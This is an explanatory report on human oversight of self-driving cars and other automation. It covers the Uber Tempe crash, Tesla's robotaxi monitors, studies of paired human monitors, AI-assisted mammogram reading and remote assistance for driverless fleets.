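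Uber considered only the second person's note-taking. The NTSB pointed out that this person could also spot a hazard and act to prevent a crash, and that having a colleague in the car reminded the driver of the job. The tablet also created a new distraction, because a lone driver had to look away from the road to use it, even if only rarely.

The smaller crew also weakened peer reporting. Uber encouraged employees to report colleagues who broke its rules, which included a ban on phones, but a driver working alone has no colleague in the car to see a violation. Nobody ever reported the driver in the Tempe crash, who received an award for overall performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

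### The unused video and the NTSB's findings

Uber could have discovered the phone use, because a camera in each test car filmed the driver. Managers said they checked some recordings at random, but the company could not document how often, and acknowledged that it usually looked only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. These cases should have warned Uber that the problem went beyond one employee. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash before it happened.

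The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that the driver, distracted by the phone, failed to watch the road and the automated system. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture had led to inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which contributed to the crash. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

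Fortune (2019) noted that Uber had changed from two drivers to one less than five months before the crash, while companies such as General Motors' Cruise used two. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* also reported the change. The NTSB found that removing the second person gave the remaining driver more to do and took away a layer of protection that would have reduced the risk of testing. It also found that the smaller crew made Uber's poor oversight more harmful, but it did not find that a second person would have prevented Herzberg's death.

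A warning from the passenger seat might have come too late. After the car left the curve, there were about 1.9 seconds in which full braking would still have stopped it. In that time the second person would have had to look up from the laptop, recognise the danger and shout, and the driver would have had to react. A colleague's presence might more plausibly have kept the driver from watching a show. Experiments on pairs would be needed to measure how much two watchers catch in general.

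### Selection, training and hours after Tempe

Uber screened its drivers and trained them for at least three weeks. Applicants had to be at least 21, with one to three years of driving experience depending on age, no more than three minor traffic violations in the previous three years and no serious ones in the previous seven. On a closed track, trainees practised with obstacles that included motorised dummies imitating people who cross outside a crosswalk, as happened in Tempe. They had to pass a written test and a driving test, and then drove on public roads with a mentor. The NTSB ruled out the driver's licence, experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

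Uber stopped all road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the driver's job considerably:

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Maximum driving time | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat |
| Compulsory break | 20 to 40 minutes after 4.5 hours | After 2 hours |
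| Check on attention | Cabin video that managers rarely reviewed | Camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |
| Phone rule | Part of a general booklet | Separate document that each driver signs |

The person in the driver's seat now only watches the road and takes over when necessary, while the person beside them records events and acts as a second monitor. New staff receive at least 30 hours of instruction before they operate a test car, including how the two should communicate. They must pass tests at the end and recertify every year. If both are qualified to drive, they can swap seats every two hours and cover eight hours between them.

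In the laboratory results, most of the decline in attention came within 35 minutes, so the new two-hour break rule protects drivers from exhaustion more than from the early loss of attention. For the first two hours, Uber's programme relies on the camera and the second person in the vehicle. The NTSB judged that these two measures only begin to address the weaknesses in oversight. Uber made all the changes at about the same time, along with improvements to the software, so it is impossible to tell from its later record which of them mattered most.

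Other companies can draw on voluntary industry guidance. In March 2015, the engineering association SAE International published J3018, its guidelines for testing prototype automated vehicles on public roads. The guidelines assume that a person inside the car supervises the test, and cover how to train and oversee that person, how to choose test routes and how to move in stages to harder roads. They do not set performance criteria or test procedures. In November 2019, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice on selecting, training and overseeing test drivers.

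California makes such conditions compulsory. Its 2014 testing rules required test drivers to have held a licence for three years with a nearly clean record, and excluded anyone convicted of driving under the influence in the previous ten years. Drivers also had to complete a company-run training programme that included practice in recovering from hazardous situations. These conditions exclude people with poor driving records, but the driver in Tempe had met the employer's standards for selection and training and still stopped watching.

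Arizona required much less. Its governor issued an order 17 days before the crash that required a company testing without anyone in the car to tell the state in writing that the car could stop safely after a failure. A company with a safety driver on board did not have to do this. The order treated the driver's presence as sufficient protection and required nothing to keep the driver attentive. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require every company to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing inattentive drivers, and have experts review the application.

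Rules varied widely by state. According to Sumwalt, 21 states had no regulations on testing automated vehicles in 2019. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the driver's engagement was reasonable and invited them to submit voluntary safety reports. Only 16 companies had submitted one by the time of the NTSB's report, although 62 held testing permits in California alone.

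Uber later abandoned its own programme but has since returned to the field. *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that driverless tests were under way in the Bay Area in November 2026.

### Tesla's in-car monitors

When Tesla's robotaxi service began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee monitored the car from the front passenger seat, out of easy reach of the steering wheel and pedals. A monitor in that seat can watch for trouble and request a stop but is poorly placed to swerve or brake in the last second, when a safety driver is most needed.

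In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the Austin service was removing its monitors, but the change seems to have taken much longer. In August, IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) reported signs, based on data from a website that tracks the cars, that the service had only then become fully driverless.

Tesla has publicly used mileage figures to support its driverless service. In July 2026, its head of AI cited more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Six weeks later, Tesla announced that the total had reached 1 million miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

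A clean record over 380,000 miles is weak evidence about the rate of rare crashes. If no event occurs in *n* miles, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at three in *n*, with 95% confidence. Here that limit is about one notable incident every 127,000 miles. The figure also depends on what Tesla considers notable.

More importantly, these miles cannot be the reason Tesla removed its first monitors, because the cars drove those miles after the monitors had left. To justify the removal, a company would need evidence from supervised trips, such as how often monitors intervened and what would have happened without the intervention. Even that evidence can mislead, because complacent monitors intervene less often, which makes the software look better than it is. A company can reduce this problem by having engineers review recordings for mistakes the monitor missed.

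Later results look stronger. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated news item, says that Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, from October 2026, covered 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) with no injuries, where human drivers would be expected to have nine injury crashes. If the comparison is fair, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But the service did not run between midnight and six in the morning, so a fair comparison would exclude human crashes during those hours.

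Whether a car carries a monitor also depends on local law. *自动驾驶爱好者，下一批Robotaxi初期会不会配安全员啊？* (马力工坊, 2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, lists four cities in Texas and three in Florida where Tesla's robotaxis ran without monitors in early December 2026. In Dallas and Houston, they had run without monitors since service began in April. Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had safety drivers because of local rules.

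On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced that it had reached a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included miles with a monitor on board. Part of the fleet is now Cybercabs, two-door cars with no steering wheel or pedals, so an employee sitting in one could not take over the driving as a safety driver does. Cybercabs were operating in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to introduce them in Miami on 10 December.

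## Whether two monitors catch more than one

Companies that doubt one person's attention often add a second, as Uber did in its test cars after the crash in Tempe. The argument comes from engineering, where a spare pump can keep a plant running when the first one fails. Suppose each person catches a share *p* of failures, and a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. Both then miss a failure with probability (1 − p)², so together they catch this share:

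1 − (1 − p)²

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) calculates that two inspectors who each find 70% of faulty parts would together find 91%, and that a third inspector would raise the total to 97.3%.

People who do the same job often miss the same things. If 10% of failures never appear on the screen that the monitors share, they will catch at most 90%, however many monitors there are. Engineers call this a common cause failure. According to the NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, extra copies of a machine cannot reduce the chance of total failure below the chance of an event that disables all of them.

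Social loafing lowers *p*, the share of failures each person catches, because people who share responsibility put in less effort. A pair does no better than one person working alone if each member's share falls from *p* to 1 − √(1 − *p*). That means a fall from 70% to 45%, or from 90% to 68%. Loafing therefore has to be considerable to cancel the whole gain from a second person, as long as the two people's misses remain independent.

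### Two people on the same task

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured the loss with 36 people, nearly all students. Each person did three jobs at once in a simulated chemical plant control room. One job was to check an automated controller by opening two readings and comparing them with its diagnosis. Some worked alone. Others believed that a partner at the next desk was making the same checks and that only the pair's combined result would count. Partners could not see each other's screens or talk.

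The controller made 144 decisions in about 48 minutes. A check counted for the pair if either member completed it.

| | Completed checks out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.3 |
| One member of a pair | 84.6 |
| Both members of a pair together | 125.0 |
| Two independent people at the solo rate (calculated) | 137 |

Each member of a pair made a quarter fewer checks than a person working alone. Two people who each made 84.6 checks at random would together cover about 120 decisions. The pairs covered 125, so there is no sign that partners kept choosing the same ones. They fell short of 137 because each member put in less effort.

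The pairs' lead over solo workers was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and Cymek and colleagues conclude that the second person did not make the system more reliable. The data do not support so strong a claim. If half the participants worked in pairs, there were only nine pairs, too few to rule out a real gain of 13 checks. The trend over time is more worrying, because pairs were ahead for about the first eight minutes, but then solo workers improved while paired workers slackened slightly, and most of the lead disappeared.

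The controller never failed in that experiment, so the study measured checks rather than caught failures. Cymek's later study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures. Paired monitors who expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. By the formula, a 25% drop cancels the gain from a second monitor only if one person alone already catches about 89% of failures, so a second monitor helps least where the first is already very good.

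Other participants in the 2018 study worked in pairs but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as carefully as people working alone, and as a pair they then caught more than a person working alone did. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing. Individual feedback is easy to provide, since a control room usually logs who opened which reading. However, these participants expected feedback once, after a short session. Employees who receive a score every week may respond less, especially if a bad score has no consequences.

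### Why a larger crew can do worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to add guards at nuclear sites. In his article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make a site less secure, partly because each might rely on the others.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, sets out the numbers behind this warning. One guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn considers it more plausible that each addition multiplies individual effectiveness by 0.85, or perhaps by 0.95. Putting these three assumptions into the redundancy formula gives very different results for the whole crew:

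| Guards | Each loses 15 points per addition | Each keeps 85% per addition | Each keeps 95% per addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, five guards do worse than one and six are useless. Under Bunn's alternatives, extra guards soon add little, but the crew's performance does not collapse. Nobody had public data on how performance actually changes as guards are added. The Berlin experiments fit the first step of Sagan's model, since a drop from 75% to 60% is a loss of one fifth and the paired monitors lost one quarter. The experiments tested only pairs, so they don't show the effect of adding a third or fourth person.

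In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka cites a 1989 study in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when spotting brief flashes on a screen.

Bunn also notes that how an organisation adds people can matter as much as how many it adds. Longer shifts tire the guards, and managers who recruit in a hurry may lower their standards and shorten the training. But a larger force can also make each guard more effective, because guards who feel hopelessly outnumbered may run away. An overseer who faces a queue alone during a blackout might likewise work better alongside a colleague.

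### Two people with divided tasks

In many crews, both people are responsible for safety, but only one has monitoring as their main job. Skitka's report describes a flight simulation of this kind with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot also had to watch the gauges while working on 75 multiplication problems. An automated aid announced most events, but it failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. Participants could detect these errors by checking the gauges, which were always correct.

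Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that pairs and solo operators were equally likely to miss events that the automation did not flag and to follow its wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unflagged events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A short lesson on how people over-rely on automation helped more than a second person did, reducing the number of wrong instructions participants followed from 3.84 to 2.59.

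Skitka did not record where people looked, so the results do not show whether the co-pilots loafed, were too busy with arithmetic or noticed a problem and kept quiet. In a parallel simulation with professional pilots, two-person crews also made these errors, so a second pilot does not eliminate them. But the simulation had no matching group of pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether a second pilot makes them less common.

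Uber's original test crews, with a driver and a note-taker, divided the work in a similar way. The simulation suggests that a second person in this role may do little to help detect sudden failures. It is much weaker evidence on whether a second person keeps the driver off the phone, because students in a laboratory know that someone is observing them. A fair test would compare cabin video from many one-person and two-person shifts, counting glances away from the road and hazards that only the second person noticed.

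### One person checking after another

When a decision can wait, a second checker can review it after the first. The organisation then has to choose whether the second checker sees the first checker's verdict. Researchers call the check blinded if the verdict stays hidden.

In 2022, Cymek and Manzey ran two experiments to compare hiding the first checker's verdict from the second with showing it. Participants did a simulated quality check of chemicals alongside two other jobs. When the verdict was hidden, neither checker reduced their effort. In the other experiment, second checkers saw the verdicts of a partner who was nearly always right. They checked much less than people working alone, missed more defects, and did not put the effort they saved into their other work. First checkers did not slacken, perhaps because they knew a colleague would see their results. In both experiments, pairs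 still found more defects than one person.

The clearest evidence that a second person helps comes from a 2024 study by Cymek, which repeated the comparison but gave participants only one task. They searched 320 blurred images, made to look like mammograms, for the letter E among similar-looking Fs. In the blinded experiment, people working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%. Two people working independently at the solo rate would have found about 64%. The pairs did better than this because their members individually found slightly more than the solo searchers, a difference small enough to be chance.

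Showing second checkers the first checker's verdict did little harm this time. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first checkers and 7.6 for people working alone, and the difference from solo work could be chance. In the last quarter of the experiment, Cymek removed all the first checker's marks to imitate a good colleague who had become tired. Pairs still found 67% of the targets, close to the 70% that blinded pairs had found. Cymek suggests that people rely on a partner more when other tasks compete for their attention, which would explain why the 2022 result was worse. Most overseers who handle several vehicles or alerts at once face such competing demands.

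An overseer who reviews an AI system's output is a second checker, after the machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 students inspect circuit boards for defects. Half received boards on which a robot had already marked defects. The robot appeared to make no mistakes for three quarters of the session, then missed five defects. Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these, while those who worked alone found 4.2. Both groups searched for equally long and covered about the same area, so the students with the robot apparently looked at the defects without noticing them. A manager who measures only review time would not detect the problem.

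### Double reading of mammograms

Most of the field evidence comes from breast screening. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improves detection but roughly doubles the work. The size of the gain is less certain. Cymek's literature review lists some studies that found a small advantage over one reader, one that found none, and one in which the additional false alarms outweighed the additional cancers detected. A Dutch comparison found that blinded second readings detected marginally more cancers than unblinded ones, with slightly more false alarms. None of these studies measured effort, so they cannot show whether radiologists try less hard when a colleague reads the same mammogram.

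Two readers still miss many breast cancers. Germany's screening programme detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two radiologists read each scan, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A third radiologist would probably not have found some of the missed tumours, because they were too faint for anyone to see or had not yet grown.

Researchers are testing whether software can do part of the second reader's job. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software was used to highlight suspicious areas and to determine whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. About 90% of scans went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the number of readings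 fell by 44%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's main result, the rate of cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed later. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading. The difference could be chance, but the result showed that AI support was not worse by more than the trial's margin of 20%. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with about a million screenings and found no difference in detection or recalls between AI-supported and double reading. For most scans, then, one radiologist with good software can replace two radiologists. The trial kept a second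 radiologist for the highest-risk scans, so it does not show that one is enough for those.

A second opinion also has to be upheld when disagreements are settled. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with software for about 45,600 past screenings from two British centres, and had pairs of specialists settle the disputed cases. The final results were about as accurate as with two human readers. Reading time fell by an estimated 40%, even though the specialists had 53% more cases to settle.

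Most of what the additional reader contributed was lost when the specialists reviewed the cases. Before their review, the first reader or the software had flagged 32% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. Afterwards, only 9% and 6% were still flagged. The specialists overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer. They were not always careless, because in 36 of the 84 cases with a known tumour location the software had marked the wrong place.

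People may be more willing to contradict software than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists saw the first reader's marks before giving their own verdict. The odds that they corrected a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from software as when it came from a person. They also corrected more errors when they knew which of the two had made the first reading (19.1%, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know). Radiologists who know a program's typical mistakes may be more sceptical of it than the students were of their seemingly perfect robot.

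### When a second monitor is worth the cost

Staffing a second post around the clock takes about five more employees, so it should go where one person misses a lot and each miss has serious consequences. In Cymek's image search, a solo searcher missed most of the targets. Across 320 images with 36 targets, a solo searcher found about 14 and raised 1.6 false alarms, while a blinded pair found between 25 and 26 and raised 3.0. The second person added about 11 finds and 1.4 false alarms. If targets were 20 times rarer and people behaved the same way, the second person would add roughly two finds for every five false alarms, which may still be worthwhile when looking for cancer but not when looking for spam.

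The time available limits how a second monitor can be used. A second person can wait days to review a decision to withdraw someone's benefits, but a safety driver's colleague has to react at the same moment as the driver and can do little without their own brake pedal.

When there is time for a separate check, the second person should record a verdict before seeing the first person's, particularly if the second person has other work. This takes more work than glancing at a colleague's answer because the second person has to redo the whole job. Giving the second monitor different information also helps. For example, a monitor with another camera view can catch failures that the first could not have seen. A trading firm also gains some independence by having risk staff who do not answer to the traders.

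Each monitor should also expect to be scored individually. Real failures may be too rare to score anyone fairly, but employers can plant artificial ones. Airports already insert fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert, and they could use the same images to measure how often each screener in a pair misses one. Without individual scores, a law that requires two-person crews could double the payroll and leave detection almost unchanged.

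An organisation that cannot afford two monitors for every decision can reserve the second for the riskiest ones, as the Swedish trial did. A robotaxi company might let one assistant guide a car round a parked van but require two to agree before the car enters a level crossing. It would also have to decide what the car does if they disagree, and include the wait for a second assistant in its staffing calculation.

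## Remote assistants for driverless fleets

A driverless car that gets stuck can usually wait a few seconds for advice, so a small group of people can serve a large fleet. In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies how they organise this work. Their replies are the most detailed public account of it, although the companies were answering a critic and left out several figures he had requested.

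Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff only advise. Tesla, the seventh, lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the job with that of a dispatcher who passes information to a human truck driver. Aurora's driverless trucks have no function for steering or braking them remotely.

### One request, from car to assistant and back

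Suppose roadworks block a Waymo car's lane and the software cannot tell which way round them is open. According to Waymo's letter, the car sends a request, and the company's system matches it with a free assistant certified for that type of problem. The assistant looks at the scene and suggests a path. Waymo reports that data takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between the car and a centre abroad, compared with 150 for an American one.

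The car then checks the path against what its sensors detect, and can follow it, delay or reject it. In one case Waymo filmed, the car waited until the road was clear because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path. The exchange takes seconds on average. Afterwards the assistant returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city.

Waymo's cars also send requests when they could safely continue alone, and the company told Markey that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an assistant answers. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as a check on whether a passenger has left the car dirty.

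Emergencies take longer to handle. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, and the child reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. Waymo's Event Response Team, which handles such cases, works entirely in the United States.

### Why assistants can share a fleet

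Any qualified assistant can take the next request because the car keeps control of its driving while it waits, and the assistant needs to understand only the scene in front of that car without having followed the trip from the start.

Assistants can only handle the types of case they are certified for, so an available assistant in the Philippines cannot take over when a car in Phoenix has a collision. Waymo's assistants therefore form several overlapping groups instead of a single pool. Smaller groups need proportionally more reserve staff, as the queueing calculations show.

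Remote driving is even harder to share across cars, because an assistant who is moving one car cannot leave it to help another. Tesla's staff can take control only when a car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla's letter describes this as a last resort, useful for moving a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker. Waymo has a more limited tool that moves a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

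Transmission delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla, the company for which delay matters most, gave Markey no figures for it. In July, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla's crash filings to NHTSA included one classified as a remote operator collision.

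The companies that disclosed their average one-way delays reported figures from 100 to 300 milliseconds. Markey's office considers this spread a serious risk and notes that no research or federal standard establishes a safe delay for remote assistance. But an extra tenth of a second makes little difference when the car is stationary and a person needs several seconds to understand the scene. A long delay is more dangerous if the car is moving or the scene is changing quickly.

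### What the companies disclosed

The table combines the seven letters with details that companies later gave Markey's office. A dash means that a company gave no specific information.

| | Duties | Location | Licence | Screening | Training | Shift | Breaks | Recertification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advice only | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Five years' driving history, clean record, drug and alcohol test | Courses, shadowing, assisted practice, assessment | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and others, away from the desk | – |
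| May Mobility | Suggests or approves driving choices | Michigan | US | Criminal, driving and sex-offender checks | Multi-day course, simulation, certification, supervised live practice | 7¾ hours plus lunch | 10 minutes per 75 worked, plus 30-minute lunch | – |
| Motional | Approves or suggests paths | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | Background check | About 60 days | – | – | Ongoing training, no interval given |
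| Nuro | Limited, structured input | US | US | Clean driving record, regular drug tests | Structured qualification programme | – | – | – |
| Tesla | Advice, path changes, remote driving as a last resort | Texas, California | US, held for three years | Criminal and driving checks, drug test | Classroom, driving, simulated cases, sign-off by a team lead | About 7½ hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30-minute lunch | – |
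| Waymo | Advice; a US team handles emergencies | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | US or Philippine | Five years' clean record, criminal check, drug, colour-vision and spatial tests | Lectures, simulation, supervised live work, a test for each request type | About nine hours | Assistants can log out when tired | Every six months |
| Zoox | Advice and suggested paths | US, several centres | Valid licence | Background and driving checks, drug test | Follows California's rules; more when tools or service areas change | – | Regular breaks and lunch | – |

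Only Motional gave the length of its training, which lasts 60 days and includes classroom work, practice on a closed course and work supervised by an instructor. None of the companies published pass rates or showed that better training leads to fewer wrong answers.

Only Waymo reported a fixed interval for recertification. It also suspends an assistant's certificate immediately after a mistake, until the person completes further training. Waymo logs every interaction but checks only a sample for quality, so a wrong answer with no visible consequences could go unnoticed and not lead to suspension. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. The audit covered training and whether staff were assisting the vehicles rather than driving them.

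Waymo judges its assistants by correctness and handling time, and Motional also measures how quickly its staff connect and resolve a request. Fast answers keep queues short, but assistants under pressure to answer quickly may look less carefully. Managers could check for this by comparing the error rates of their fastest and slowest assistants.

Working hours differ more than any other condition in the letters. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four-day and three-day weeks, for an average of 42 hours a week. May Mobility's assistants are on site for eight and a quarter hours, including 80 minutes of breaks. Before each shift, they answer a questionnaire on whether they are rested and sober, and a manager assesses whether they are fit to work.

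Laboratory research on vigilance cannot show which schedule is safer, because the volunteers watched continuously, while remote assistants wait for a call and then concentrate on one problem. May Mobility's breaks are a sensible precaution, and a 12-hour night shift raises a concern about fatigue. The companies record their assistants' sessions, so they could test for fatigue by comparing error rates in the first and last hours of a shift. None of the letters includes such a comparison.

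Zoox's letter describes the clearest plan for an overload. Zoox monitors its assistants' workload in real time and, if it gets too high, can bring in more staff, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. Reducing the number of robotaxis is often quicker than finding trained people, but it works best when the load builds up gradually. If a blackout stops all the cars at once, those already on the road will still need help.

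### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Of the seven companies, only Waymo disclosed enough to estimate a supervision ratio. It has 3,000 cars and about 70 people on duty, and Waymo's count of those people includes its Event Response Team. If all the cars were on the road, each person would serve about 43 of them.

Cars that are charging or parked in a depot rarely need advice, so the real load is lighter. Waymo's mileage allows a better estimate. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week. At an assumed average of 15 mph, including stops, that is about 267,000 hours of driving, or an average of roughly 1,600 cars on the road at a time. Each assistant would then serve about 23 active cars, or about 17 if the average speed were 20 mph. These figures are averages over the whole week, and the number at the busiest hour could be much higher.

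A ratio of 23 active cars per assistant can't be judged without knowing how often the cars need help and how long each request takes. If requests take one minute each and every car needs help once every two hours, the assistant has less than 12 minutes of work an hour. If every car needs help once every 20 minutes, the assistant has 69 minutes of work an hour, and the queue keeps growing.

Waymo's figures set an upper limit on how often its cars receive remote help. Seventy assistants on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly paid trips. If an answered request takes 30 seconds, the cars cannot average more than about 3.5 answered requests per trip. The real figure must be lower, because assistants need free time between requests to prevent long queues, but it could be one request per trip or one per hundred trips.

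All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their vehicles use remote assistance. Waymo said this was confidential, along with its ratio of assistants to vehicles, incident logs and operating manuals. It argued that competitors could use the data to learn about its engineering progress and growth plans. May Mobility also called its figures confidential and said that companies count sessions differently, so comparisons could be misleading.

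Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well the system performs, because the cars resolve most of them alone. This is a fair objection to using the raw number as a measure of autonomy, but a weaker reason to withhold everything, because staffing depends on the requests that take up an assistant's time. Waymo could count only the requests that assistants answered, and publish the number per 1,000 miles, the average handling time and the longest waits.

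Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of interactions with remote assistants in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This suggests that the cars had learned to get round such obstacles, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of requests rose or fell. The assistants' workload would have fallen sharply if other requests stayed constant, but it could have risen if those requests multiplied as the service grew.

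### What the San Francisco blackout did to demand

On 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights faster than its remote assistants could answer. The number of requests is not public, but the number of affected cars gives some idea of the scale.

The power cut stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese. Cortese, a California state senator, was promoting a bill on driverless vehicles, so he had an interest in emphasising the disruption. If the number is right, and Waymo had as many assistants on duty that day as it reported two months later, there were about 21 stalled cars for every assistant worldwide. At one minute per car, clearing them would have taken about 21 minutes, even with every assistant working only on those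 cars. Cars that blocked each other, or needed someone on the street, would have taken longer.

Emergency workers who tried to reach the companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes. If the same staff handle these calls and requests from the cars, the two compete for their attention. The emergency calls are often more urgent, as when a stalled robotaxi is blocking a fire crew.

Waymo's four centres can take over each other's work, which protects the service if one fails. This helps less with a surge in requests from one city, because the total number of assistants stays the same until Waymo calls in more. Better software may then help more than extra staff, because a car that can cross a junction with failed traffic lights without confirmation doesn't add to the queue.

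### The school bus in Austin

The companies mainly respond to concerns about remote staff by saying that the vehicle stays safe without them. Aurora requires that a truck be no less safe if nobody answers a request, for instance because it can pull off the motorway by itself. Zoox told Markey that a robotaxi would not act on advice that conflicts with reality or poses a safety risk, even if the assistant had been looking at outdated images. All seven companies gave some similar assurance.

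A case in Austin, Texas, tests that claim. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road. The bus was flashing red lights and had extended two stop arms, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. The car stopped. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what followed:

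1. The car sent a request to remote assistance with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
2. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
3. The car drove on and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out.

Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, including one directly behind the Waymo car, so ordinary drivers make this error too. But the Waymo car had initially done better by stopping, and it moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer.

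The case contradicts the assurance that the software will reject an assistant's dangerous advice. It does not disprove the narrower claim that a car is safe when nobody answers, because the car was obeying the law as long as it waited.

Whether the software can catch a mistake depends on the type of advice. If an assistant suggests a path that leads into a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the conflict. In Austin the assistant supplied a fact, which the car had requested because its own reading was in some way insufficient. To reject the answer, the software would have had to rank its own reading of the lights and stop arms above the assistant's. A company that relies on the software to reject bad advice should therefore test this separately for suggested paths and for answers to questions of fact.

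Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. The assistant worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain the error. A slow connection is also unlikely to explain it, because the car had already stopped and the arms were still out when it left. The assistant may have misread the picture, had a poor view or answered too quickly. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

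A stopped car can wait for a second assistant's opinion, although this would not help if both assistants saw the same unclear picture. The car could also stay put when the picture is unclear, but it would then sometimes block traffic behind a parked bus.

### Later investigations

The Austin case was one of many involving school buses, and most of the public evidence does not show whether an assistant was involved in the others. Waymo had recalled its software in December 2025 because cars could pass a school bus after slowing or stopping for it. It had finished installing the fix on 17 November, eight weeks before the January case. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reported a further case on 25 March.

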